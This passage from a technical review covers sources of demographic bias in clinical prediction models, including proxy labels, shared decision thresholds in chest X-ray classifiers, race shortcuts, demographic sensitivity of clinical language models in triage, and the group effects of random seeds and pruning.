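A developer who has only cost data can still choose the inputs. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses and the same needs, but one lives next to a clinic and so spends more. Including distance to the clinic as an input improves the prediction of cost but worsens the prediction of need. If distance moves each prediction up or down by one unit and is unrelated to need among patients with the same diagnoses, including it adds 1 to the average squared error in predicting need. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a more general rule for linear inputs like this one. Leaving out an input improves the prediction of the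 true outcome if, given the other inputs, that input correlates in opposite directions with the proxy and the true outcome.

They tested the idea on the same synthetic records with two models of future cost. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic traits. At every program size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year. Extra inputs generally do help, as the usual advice holds, if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise.

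This result matters to the dispute over race inputs because, when the label is a biased proxy, race or a close substitute for it can help the model reproduce the bias. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organizations, tells developers to focus on the variable a model predicts and not on its inputs. Manski (2021) quotes that advice in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* and asks opponents of race inputs to show that removing them does more good than harm. But the Playbook's advice assumes that the model already predicts the right target.

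### Random and systematic errors

Label errors that are random within a group mainly distort measured performance. Suppose 10% of the test labels in group B are wrong at random and all those in group A are right. A model that is truly 90% accurate in both groups will appear 90% accurate in A but 82% accurate in B, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Petersen and colleagues cite chest X-ray collections in which the oldest patients had the most label errors, so an audit by age could show a similar gap caused by the labels alone.

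Training can still work despite such errors, although it needs more data. In group B, a true risk of p appears in the records as 0.1 + 0.8p. Patients within the group still rank in the same order of risk, and a true risk of 50% still appears as 50%, so a 50% cut-off classifies them as it would with correct labels. Petersen and colleagues make this point about the learned boundary, but it is less reassuring for clinical models, which often use much lower cut-offs. A true risk of 5% would appear as 14%. If the model can distinguish the groups, everyone in group B would reach a cut-off of 10%.

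Systematic errors move the boundary in a consistent direction. Petersen and colleagues give the example of coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disease of the heart's small vessels that doctors are thought to underdiagnose mainly in women. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease in every man who has it but in only 60% of the women who do, whether because they misread women's symptoms or never order the test. A model that fits these records perfectly predicts a 9% risk for a woman whose true risk is 15%. At a cut-off of 10%, it misses her and every other woman whose true risk is between 10% and 16.7%.

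If the test records come from the same doctors, 9% of such women will have a recorded diagnosis and the model will look perfectly calibrated. Constraints that equalize error rates don't solve the problem either, because they count errors against the same labels. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) tested fairness constraints in a simulation of lending with biased outcomes. Requiring equal approval rates removed the disparities only when the bias was a uniform shift, and every other constraint failed.

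### Choosing and checking a label

The *Playbook* recommends stating the ideal target before looking at the data, by asking which decision the score will inform and what the decision-maker would most like to know. The developer then finds out which variable the model actually predicts. In one example, a manager describes a product as a "risk engine", and only the vendor's promotional material reveals that it predicts cost. Based on work with dozens of organizations, the *Playbook* reports that bias comes far more often from choosing the wrong target than from predicting the right one poorly.

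Detecting a mismatch between the stand-in and the intended outcome requires evidence other than the label. The easiest evidence to get is usually a second outcome in the same records, such as the blood pressure and laboratory results that Obermeyer and colleagues used. These measurements depend less on billing and on a doctor's judgment than costs and diagnoses do, although a patient still has to see someone to have them taken.

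Developers can also have experts relabel a sample of cases, or they can obtain a more reliable test. Petersen and colleagues describe a dermatology study in which further training on images with biopsy-proven diagnoses greatly reduced the models' performance differences between skin colors. The images also added to the training data, so the better labels may not explain the whole improvement. A panel of experts is a weaker check than a biopsy when the experts share the bias, as they might when they assess the pain of Black patients.

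For pain, patients' own reports are the obvious alternative. Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict the pain patients reported from their knee X-rays, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues list this work among the cases in which a label closer to the true outcome improved performance and reduced racial inequity. Self-reports also have errors, since people may use a pain scale differently and some never fill in the questionnaire.

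Another option is to estimate the correct labels with a statistical model of how doctors detect the disease. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) did this for chronic kidney disease, which doctors tend to find later in patients without diabetes because they monitor those patients less. Training on the corrected labels raised the estimated risk for these patients without lowering it for the better-monitored ones, and calibration improved. Petersen and colleagues warn that the quality of such corrections depends on how accurate their assumptions about the errors are.

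### If every outcome is a proxy

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for medical need. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats medical need as a latent construct, which people reason about but no dataset records directly. Replacing cost with diagnoses arguably just swaps one biased label for another.

Developers can compare two proxies by how their errors differ between groups. On a common scale, each proxy equals the true outcome plus its own error, so subtracting one from the other cancels the true outcome and leaves the difference between the errors. If that difference varies by group, at least one of the proxies is biased. To tell which one, developers need other knowledge about how the errors arise.

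In the care-management data, that knowledge suggests that cost is the flawed measure. Black patients were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9, so doctors probably had fewer chances to record their conditions. The one extra condition recorded for Black patients at equal scores is therefore more likely to understate the difference than to overstate it. Black patients also had worse laboratory results, which doctors recording too many conditions would not explain. Guerdan and colleagues add that enrollment in a program can raise a patient's costs while improving their health, so successful care can look like greater need when cost is the measure.

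The right label depends on what the program is for, which comparing errors cannot determine. Some of the sickest patients may gain little from extra care, although health systems assume they benefit most, and neither cost nor the number of conditions measures benefit. Predicting cost would make sense if the aim were to save money, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programs do not reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises. Avoidable costs may be the closest of the three labels to that purpose, and the model trained on them put fewer Black patients in the top group than the model trained on chronic conditions.

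## Architecture, pretraining and the shared decision threshold

A developer with a sound label must still choose a network architecture, pretraining data and the score above which a patient counts as positive. Each choice could favor one group over another. The network may lack the capacity to represent a pattern that matters only in a minority, or it may learn a misleading pattern that is easier to detect than the disease. It may also inherit features from pretraining that mix signs of disease with signs of age or sex. Using one threshold for everyone produces unequal error rates if scores run higher in one group than in another. The evidence suggests that this shared threshold is the main cause of race gaps in chest X-ray models.

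### Networks for medical images

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that useful patterns are local and can appear anywhere. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and lets each patch draw information directly from all the others, including distant ones, but it has to learn from data much of what a convolutional network assumes. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reports that compact transformers tend to perform worse than convolutional networks on small and medium-sized medical datasets.

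Many developers start from an encoder, a network already trained on a large collection of images, which converts each image into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. They freeze the encoder, meaning its weights stay fixed, and train only a small classifier on the embeddings. The classifier can use only the information that the embedding retains.

Larger networks do not reliably have smaller gaps between groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared training choices on seven image datasets, two of them of skin conditions. Network depth had weak or inconsistent effects on these gaps. The pretrained weights and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, mattered more. Among models that take both images and text, increasing a Llama model from 11 to 90 billion parameters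 raised its average accuracy from 74.5% to 76.0% but widened its average gap from 10.1 to 11.1 percentage points. The gap of Gemma 3 fell from 10.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 2.1 at 12 billion, then rose to 3.2 at 27 billion. These averages cover only the five non-medical datasets, so they are indirect evidence about clinical models.

A shortcut is a pattern that accompanies a disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on medical images and text together, and five recognized pneumothorax better when a drain was present. A model that relies on drains is weakest for untreated patients, who need the alert most. If one group typically waits longer for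 treatment, such a model would miss more of that group's cases.

Shoby, Palmer and Kurian (2026), in *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification*, suggest how pretraining could cause harm. They fine-tuned a small convolutional network on images of skin lesions after it had been pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The features that responded most to disease also responded more to older and male patients, whether or not those patients had the disease. A training penalty that spread the evidence over more features cut the sensitivity gap between the sexes from 12.0 to 0.7 percentage points without lowering the AUROC. On retinal scans, the same penalty narrowed most gaps, but it widened the false positive gap between the sexes from 2.2 to 4.8 points and lowered the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.82. The researchers did not compare their network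 with one trained from scratch, so the overlap may come from the skin images rather than from pretraining.

### How one threshold creates a gap

Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1. In group A the average score is 0 for healthy patients and 1 for ill patients. In group B both averages are 0.4 higher. The model separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both groups, but a shared threshold of 1 gives the groups different error rates.

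| Group and threshold | AUROC | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, threshold 1 | 0.76 | 16% | 50% |
| B, threshold 1 | 0.76 | 27% | 66% |
| B, threshold 1.4 | 0.76 | 16% | 50% |

Group B has more false alarms and fewer missed cases. Raising B's threshold to 1.4 would remove both gaps without retraining.

A better model might not remove the differences in error rates between groups. If ill patients had an average score of 2 in group A and 2.4 in group B, the AUROC would rise to 0.92 in both groups. A shared threshold of 1.5 would still give false positive rates of 7% in group A and 14% in group B, and sensitivities of 69% and 82%.

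### Race gaps in 117 chest X-ray models

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) checked whether real gaps follow this pattern. The study used 13 public encoders and 702,206 chest, skin and retinal images from 10 public datasets. It fitted a logistic regression for each finding on each encoder's frozen features, giving 133 models, 117 of them for chest X-rays. Each model had one threshold, set to catch 80% of positive images in the validation data.

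To judge whether a gap exceeded chance, the team resampled the test patients 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together. Keeping them together mattered because, when the team shuffled the race labels among patients, about half of the false positive gaps were still significant in a test that treated every image as independent.

Two of the chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and CheXpert from Stanford, record race. The table shows how many models had a significant race gap within each hospital.

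| Measure | Models | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 117 on public encoders | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 117 on public encoders | 107 | 54 |
| AUROC | 299 replication models | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 299 replication models | 259 | 140 |

In the median model built on a public encoder, the gap between the highest and lowest false positive rates across race groups was 12 percentage points in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Chance alone would have produced gaps of about 4 and 3 points.

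When the researchers pooled all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models did have a significant AUROC gap. But all the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

The Boston results resemble the example with shifted scores. Among patients under 40, Hispanic patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. If the scores are roughly normal, each group's rates imply an AUROC just under 0.79, with Hispanic patients' scores about half a standard deviation lower. The pattern was weaker at Stanford, where the group with the fewest false positives also had the lowest sensitivity in 48 models, compared with 39 expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

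Lotfinia and colleagues used the 299 replication models to test whether pretraining causes the gap. They pretrained 22 encoders themselves, using three training methods. For some, they balanced the races in the pretraining images, deleted demographic words from the accompanying reports or added a sentence stating the patient's race, sex and age. They also included an untrained encoder with random weights. The median false positive gap within hospitals was 8.9 points with the ordinary pretraining data, 9.6 with race-balanced data and 9.3 with the untrained encoder.

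The gap appears even with an untrained encoder, so it can arise without pretraining. The other possible causes are the patients, the images, the labels and the final classifier. The team balanced the data by race only for pretraining and trained every classifier on the same unbalanced pool of images, so the experiment does not show whether balancing that pool would reduce the gap.

The team found the same contrast when it reanalyzed nine published studies. In these studies, 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate were significant, compared with at most one of 34 gaps in AUROC. In one of the studies, the dermatologists' own diagnoses also showed this contrast.

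### How far the result reaches

Finding no significant AUROC gap is weak evidence that a model performs equally well across groups, because the test can miss sizeable gaps. In Boston the median gap was 0.060, which is not small, but a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. When the researchers added noise to one group's scores until the median gap was 0.078, their test detected the gap only 64% of the time.

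False positive rates are easier to compare than sensitivity because most images lack any given finding. No race gap in sensitivity was significant within either hospital, but a shift in scores should change sensitivity as well, so the tests were probably too weak to detect some real gaps. The 117 models were also tested on the same patients, so their results are not independent.

All the classifiers used frozen features, and training the whole network might change how well it ranks patients in each group. Earlier work by Glocker and colleagues, which Lotfinia and colleagues cite, provides some evidence that the pattern persists. In that work, a convolutional network called DenseNet-121 also had similar ranking performance but different error rates across races.

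Labels are another weak point, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports and the study counted any unmentioned finding as absent. If radiologists leave out findings more often for one group, more of the model's correct detections in that group are counted as false positives. This probably explains only part of the gap. If the true false positive rate were 16% and the model detected 80% of the findings that radiologists left out, nearly one in five "negative" images would have to contain an unreported finding to raise the apparent rate to 28%.

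The models also ranked patients more accurately in some age groups than in others. Within hospitals, the AUROC gap between age groups was significant in 64 of the 117 models, and changing the decision thresholds cannot remove this gap.

### Race as a shortcut

Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but neural networks often can. The cues are spread over the whole image. Sutariya and Petersen note that even the overall distribution of gray levels is enough to reveal race (*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, 2026). Researchers therefore worry that a model might adjust its diagnosis to the patient's race.

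The main evidence for this worry comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained convolutional networks with many different settings and measured how well each network's features revealed demographic traits. Networks whose features revealed more tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race when detecting fluid around the lungs, and between 0.59 and 0.82 across the five combinations of trait and task that they highlight. The same training settings could affect both quantities, so the correlation does not prove that the networks used race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one vision-language model encoded race strongly and underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients, with larger gaps than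 radiologists had.

In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found no such link. They kept the encoder, Rad-DINO, frozen and compared three ways of adapting it to detect eight findings in the Boston X-rays. The first applied a linear classifier to the encoder's final summary of the image. The second passed that summary through a small neural network before classifying it. The third, attention pooling, learned which parts of the image and which layers of the encoder to use.

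| Adaptation | AUROC for pneumonia | AUROC for recognizing Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.791 | 0.893 |
| Small neural network | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Attention pooling | 0.855 | 0.946 |

Attention pooling was the most accurate for every finding and encoded race most strongly, but it widened some gaps between groups and narrowed others. When the team restricted pooling to the encoder's early layers, race was hardest to recognize, yet some of the largest gaps appeared.

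The two sets of results are compatible because Yang and colleagues measured error rates at a threshold, while Gupta and colleagues measured only AUROC. If a model recognized race and added a fixed amount to every score in one group, the AUROC within each group would not change. Such a model would produce exactly the pattern that Lotfinia and colleagues found, so their result does not rule out a race shortcut either.

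In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether classifiers use race. They removed from each embedding the part that predicts race linearly, then retrained the classifier. Race could be predicted with an average AUROC of 0.83, but removing it lowered the AUROC for findings by only 0.0015. Removing the part that predicts heart failure, which was harder to recognize than race, lowered it by 0.018. The type of network made no detectable difference to these decreases, although the comparison covered only six encoders.

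This test can overlook a shift in scores. If group B in the earlier example makes up a fifth of patients and the disease is equally common in both groups, removing the shift of 0.4 would change the overall AUROC by only 0.003 but B's false positive rate by 11 percentage points. A nonlinear classifier could still recognize race after the removal, with an AUROC of 0.91.

Recognizing race and diagnosing disease are separate abilities. One of the six models that Sourget and colleagues tested detected disease barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54, but its embeddings predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.80. *SHORTKIT-ML* found demographic information in embeddings even among patients with matched diagnoses, so this information isn't just a by-product of disease.

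Experiments that hide demographic cues have had mixed results. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that randomly altering training images made race harder to detect and improved fairness. Sutariya and Petersen blacked out everything except the lungs and, separately, cropped the image to a box around the lungs. In tests at another hospital, blacking out made race hardest to recognize, but the average AUROC gap between races stayed at about 0.08 and diagnosis got worse. Cropping removed less information about race, narrowed the gap slightly to 0.07 and barely affected diagnosis, but it widened the gap a little within the original hospital.

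Architecture may affect how well such cues can be hidden. Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, used a network that edits X-rays to conceal the patient's sex. Replacing its convolutional encoder with a transformer lowered the AUROC for recognizing sex by about 10 points, to 0.80. But they also removed the connections that carry fine detail around the encoder, and that change alone could have erased signs of sex.

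### Separate thresholds for each group

Separate thresholds can correct an unfairness or create one, depending on the risk that a score corresponds to in each group. In the earlier example, suppose 20% of patients in both groups have the disease. A score of 1 then corresponds to a 29% risk in group A but only 22% in group B. If B's threshold is raised to 1.4, the model flags patients in both groups once their risk reaches 29%.

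Now suppose the disease affects 20% of group A and 27% of group B. A score of 1 means a 29% risk in both groups, so the shared threshold flags patients at the same risk in each. The false positive rates are still 16% in group A and 27% in group B. Raising B's threshold to 1.4 would equalize them, but the model would then flag patients in group B only at a risk of 38% or more. A patient in group B with a 35% risk would not get follow-up, while a patient in group A with a 30% risk would.

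Yang and colleagues saw a similar conflict in practice. Among their models for recognizing X-rays with no abnormality, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

The ethical objection to race-specific risk thresholds is that they imply that missing a disease matters more in patients of one race, because a threshold sets how missed cases are weighed against false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues describe clinicians from different countries who proposed thresholds from 5% to 40% for the ovarian tumor model.

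Different thresholds can be reasonable for traits other than race. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) treats the best threshold as depending on patients' welfare, which can vary with their characteristics. Colorectal screening recommendations already imply a higher threshold at ages 76 to 85 than at 50 to 75, according to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025). Older patients plausibly have less time to benefit from screening, while race itself gives no comparable reason for a different threshold.

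Race-specific thresholds also carry a legal risk. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits racial discrimination in health programs that receive federal funds. A race-specific threshold gives two patients with the same score different results because of their race, which could lead to a legal challenge even if the aim is to make errors more equal. Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers to examine each group's threshold before retraining, but they did not test separate thresholds or discuss the law.

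Alternatively, the developer can recalibrate the scores into accurate risks within each group, then apply one risk threshold to everyone. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) supports calibration within subgroups because inaccurate risks can make a model do more harm than good at a given threshold. Using one threshold for everyone answers the objection about valuing patients differently. But recalibration still uses race, so the arguments about race terms in clinical equations apply to it too.

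Another option is to adjust for something other than race. Lotfinia and colleagues describe work by Lotter, who reduced an underdiagnosis gap between races by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. This approach can help when hospitals use the views in different proportions for different groups, and it doesn't require recording race.

Setting a separate threshold for a group requires enough patients in that group. If a threshold catches 80% of cases in a sample of 50 ill patients, that estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A threshold set at one hospital may also fail at another. When Yang and colleagues tested their models at other hospitals, fairness did not carry over consistently. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and patient trait, the models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere.

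### Clinical language models

A language model can respond directly to a patient's race, language or insurance if the text mentions it. Researchers test for this with matched cases, which keep the symptoms the same and change only the description of the patient.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests that vary the training of a single base model. The researchers had ten models rate 352 real pediatric emergency department visits on a five-level urgency scale. They then added one phrase at a time about race, insurance, housing or another circumstance, and instructed the models to ignore such details.

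The base model Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating in 16.0% of cases, but only 5.3% after fine-tuning on about 117,000 triage descriptions with urgency levels assigned by nurses. Neither size nor medical training guaranteed stable ratings. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger general model, changed 40.8% of its ratings, and the medical model MedGemma-27B-IT changed 41.2%.

The fine-tuned model still responded to relevant additions. When the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, it raised the urgency in every case, compared with 86% for the base model. It also stayed stable on 245 handbook-style cases that the researchers treat as an external test, but its training data also included 245 handbook-style cases, so the two sets may overlap.

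Much of this instability is shared across groups. Adding that the patient spoke English changed 19% of the base model's ratings, and adding that the patient needed an interpreter changed 26%. The direction of the changes shows the difference between groups more clearly. The base model raised the urgency in 17% of cases when the patient needed an interpreter, but in only 5% when the patient spoke English. After fine-tuning, both figures were 1.7%. Other differences remained, such as the fine-tuned model lowering the urgency in 7.7% of cases when the patient was described as having commercial insurance, compared with 4.0% when the patient was described as uninsured.

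Results also depend on the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added descriptions of race and sex to 150 medical exam questions and tested six models. The answer changed in 20.3% of comparisons. MedGemma 27B was the most stable at 16.0%, although a MedGemma model of the same size was among the least stable at triage. The medical model OpenBioLLM 8B changed its answers most often. Some changes may have nothing to do with race or sex, because the added sentence gave the patient's age as 45 whenever the question did not open with an age, even if the question was about a newborn.

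Accuracy differed between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points across twelve models in *FairMedQA* (2025), according to a review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). The review also describes an audit that used patients' actual outcomes to judge whether changes in triage were harmful. The audit found harmful changes after mentions of psychiatric history, homelessness, age or substance use, but not after mentions of race, language or insurance.

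Prompting can alter demographic gaps without changing the model. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. A basic prompt produced ten significant demographic differences in accuracy, while asking the models to reason step by step produced none. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts.

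Matched cases cannot reveal every bias that fine-tuning introduces. Aljohani and colleagues cite studies in which nurses' urgency ratings differed by race, language and insurance, and they trained their model on nurses' ratings. If nurses underrate symptoms that are more common in one group, the model could learn to underrate them too. Matched cases would not reveal this bias, because they change only the description of the patient and keep the symptoms the same.

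## Random seeds, pruning and privacy noise

Some technical choices in building a model can shift its results for particular groups while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. These include choosing the random seed that starts training, deleting part of a finished network to save computation, and adding noise during training to protect patients' privacy.

### Models that differ only in their seed

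The random seed is a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights and the order in which it processes patients' data. Changing the seed produces a different network from the same data and code. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the overall test but behave differently on particular patients or in new settings. The differences between these models add to the variance from drawing a new sample of patients.

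Suppose a disease leaves two signs on an image. In 90% of patients the signs appear together, so a network can rely on either. In group B, which makes up 5% of patients, only the first sign is reliable, and in group C, another 5%, only the second is. A network that relies on the first sign is 90% accurate for everyone except group C, where it is 70% accurate. A network that relies on the second sign is 70% accurate in group B instead. Both networks have an overall accuracy of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 89%, so they can't be distinguished by that measure, and the random seed may determine which group gets the worse results. A network that used both signs would reach 90%, but training can easily fail to achieve a gain of only one percentage point.

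Models with similar accuracy can give different predictions for many individuals. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares such models under several sources of randomness, including shuffled training data and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. In some settings, up to about half of the cases received conflicting predictions. These conflicts create a gap between groups only if a given model's errors affect one group more than another.

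### Retinal, skin and kidney models

The best-known medical experiments are from 2020 and used networks that are now dated. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguished underspecification from a conflict built into the data. Such a conflict can arise when doctors mark suspicious skin lesions with ink. Relying on the ink gives the best predictions on photographs of the lesions, so every network trained on those photographs should learn the same shortcut. If two identically trained networks have different flaws, the data did not force either flaw, and comparing them therefore bears directly on the dispute over data and design.

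The team trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their AUROCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set of 3,712 images. The smaller sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had almost identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with new equipment could therefore get a well-calibrated or a badly calibrated model depending on the random starting weights.

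The second experiment compared patient groups directly. Ten networks classified skin conditions, and the researchers measured accuracy by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy on types II and IV varied more between networks than overall accuracy did. The researchers then shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation small samples would produce by chance. Only accuracy on type IV, with 798 images, varied more than expected (p = 0.03). They call this result exploratory, and it is weak evidence because four independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 11% of the time.

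The third experiment used hospital records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The team trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury, using five seeds for each of three designs, and all performed similarly on the ordinary test. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Performance fell and varied more between networks. These alterations also changed the decisions of two networks that differed only in their seed, mostly for different patients.

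The kidney networks had learned hospital routines, such as when staff order blood tests, to different degrees. The experiment did not compare demographic groups, but a model that depends on such routines could perform poorly for patients whose hospital follows a different schedule. Removing the time stamps from the training data avoided this dependence and did not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test.

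### Measuring disagreement in subgroups

Changing the seed explores only some of the models a developer could have chosen. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, proposes a broader measure. It includes every model whose overall AUROC is within 0.02 of the best candidate's. For a subgroup S, the disagreement is the largest difference between any two of these models, f and g:

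disagreement in S = max |AUROC of f in S − AUROC of g in S|

Nobody can check every possible model, but the difference between any two that qualify gives a minimum for the true value.

Adu Bonsu tested the approach on predicting death in the hospital from 15 inputs. The models were trained on 39,046 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and tested on 50,650 admissions from MIMIC-IV and from eICU, which covers 208 hospitals. The study mainly compared a random forest with a logistic regression in 158 subgroups defined by traits such as age, sex, race and diagnosis.

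On the validation data, the forest had an AUROC of 0.802 and the regression 0.753, a difference more than twice the 0.02 limit for counting models as nearly equal. Of the five models tested, only gradient-boosted trees, at 0.791, came within that limit of the forest. Adu Bonsu acknowledges that the main results therefore describe disagreement between two specific models and do not give a minimum for disagreement among nearly equal ones.

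In 9 of the 158 subgroups, the difference in AUROC was clearly larger than a preset minimum. Eight of the nine were groups of patients with a cardiac diagnosis, sometimes restricted by age, sex or another trait, so they overlap heavily. Only the broad cardiac group, with 3,386 patients, was large enough for a reliable result. Among the tenth of cardiac patients with the highest predicted risk under each model, the forest predicted 45% mortality, and actual mortality was 54%. The regression predicted 25% mortality, and actual mortality was 40%.

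Comparing all five models raised the number of subgroups with a difference above the minimum from 9 to 67. But five models form ten pairs, so a large difference is more likely to arise by chance. Most of the largest differences also involved the forest, usually paired with one of the two weaker regression models.

To decide which subgroups need attention first, the framework combines disagreement with the risk of death:

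index = 0.25 × D + 0.25 × M + 0.5 × D × M

D is the AUROC difference divided by 0.30, and M is 1 − e^(−3 × mortality). With a difference of 0.09 and a mortality of 15%, D is 0.30, M is 0.36 and the index is 0.22. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest value, 0.307, which exceeds the alarm level of 0.25. But that estimate is based on only 581 patients, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.218 to 0.397. No subgroup met all the criteria for high priority. The index also partly reflects how ill a group is, so at a mortality of 15% it would be 0.09 even if the models agreed perfectly.

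### How pruning affects groups differently

Pruning removes weights from a trained network so that it needs less memory and runs faster. The usual method sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Many networks have far more weights than they need, so removing half of them may barely change average performance.

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived an upper limit on how much a group's average loss can rise. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

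rise in loss ≤ G × d + ½ × H × d²

where d is the distance that pruning moves the weights. G is the size of the group's gradient, which measures how fast the group's loss changes as the weights begin to move. H is the curvature, which measures how sharply that change accelerates.

Training stops when the gradient for all patients together is close to zero, but the gradients for separate groups can still be large if they cancel each other out. In the earlier pooled-slope example, 90% of patients have a true slope of 1 and 10% have a slope of 3, and the fitted slope is 1.2. The gradient of the squared slope error is 2 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.4 for the majority and 2 × (1.2 − 3) = −3.6 for the minority. Weighted by group size, these cancel because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.1 × 3.6. The minority's gradient is nine times as large because it has to offset the gradient of a group with nine times as many patients.

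If pruning sets this slope to zero, the majority's error rises from 0.04 to 1 and the minority's from 3.24 to 9. Both groups have the same curvature, so the difference between these increases comes entirely from their gradients. A large gradient can lead to harm but doesn't always. If the minority's true slope were 0, the fitted slope would be 0.9, and pruning it to zero would eliminate the minority's error.

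For classification, the curvature depends partly on how close predictions are to the decision boundary, here a probability of 50%, through the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the boundary but only 0.05 for a prediction of 95%. If pruning lowers the log-odds by 0.2 for two patients with predictions of 52% and 95%, the first prediction falls to 47%, which reverses the decision, while the second falls only to 94%. A group with many uncertain predictions can therefore be harmed more by the same disturbance.

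Tran and colleagues found the expected pattern in a network that classified photographs of faces by ethnicity. As pruning increased, accuracy held steady or rose for White people, who made up 42% of the data, and dropped sharply for the smallest group, which made up 7%. Retraining with a constraint that pushes every group's loss toward the overall loss could reduce such gaps. Overall accuracy sometimes fell only slightly. But in a small network with 90% of its weights removed, applying the constraint after pruning cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 13.4 to 5 percentage points and lowered overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%. None of these experiments involved patients.

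### Rare diseases and patient groups

The main clinical study of pruning concerns rare diseases. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023), Holste, Jiang and colleagues used the NIH chest X-rays and 257,018 from the Boston hospital. They added labels for five rare findings, so the number of training images per finding ranged from under 100 to more than 70,000. For each collection, they trained 30 networks with different seeds and removed up to 95% of the weights in 5% steps.

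Average performance first fell significantly when pruning had removed 65% of the weights in the NIH networks and 60% in the Boston networks. Detection tended to deteriorate with less pruning for diseases that were rarer in the training data. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the level of pruning at which detection performance had dropped by a fifth was 0.61 in the NIH data and 0.93 in the Boston data. At 95% pruning, rare diseases also had the largest relative losses in performance. Performance fell at more similar rates for diseases that often occurred together.

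The researchers also identified the 5% of NIH test images on which the original and heavily pruned networks disagreed most. The five rarest findings were 3 to 15 times as common in these images as in the rest, and images showing at least four diseases were 3.2 times as common. Six radiologists reviewed 240 images and tended to rate those on which the networks disagreed most as harder to diagnose and lower in quality, but these differences were not statistically significant.

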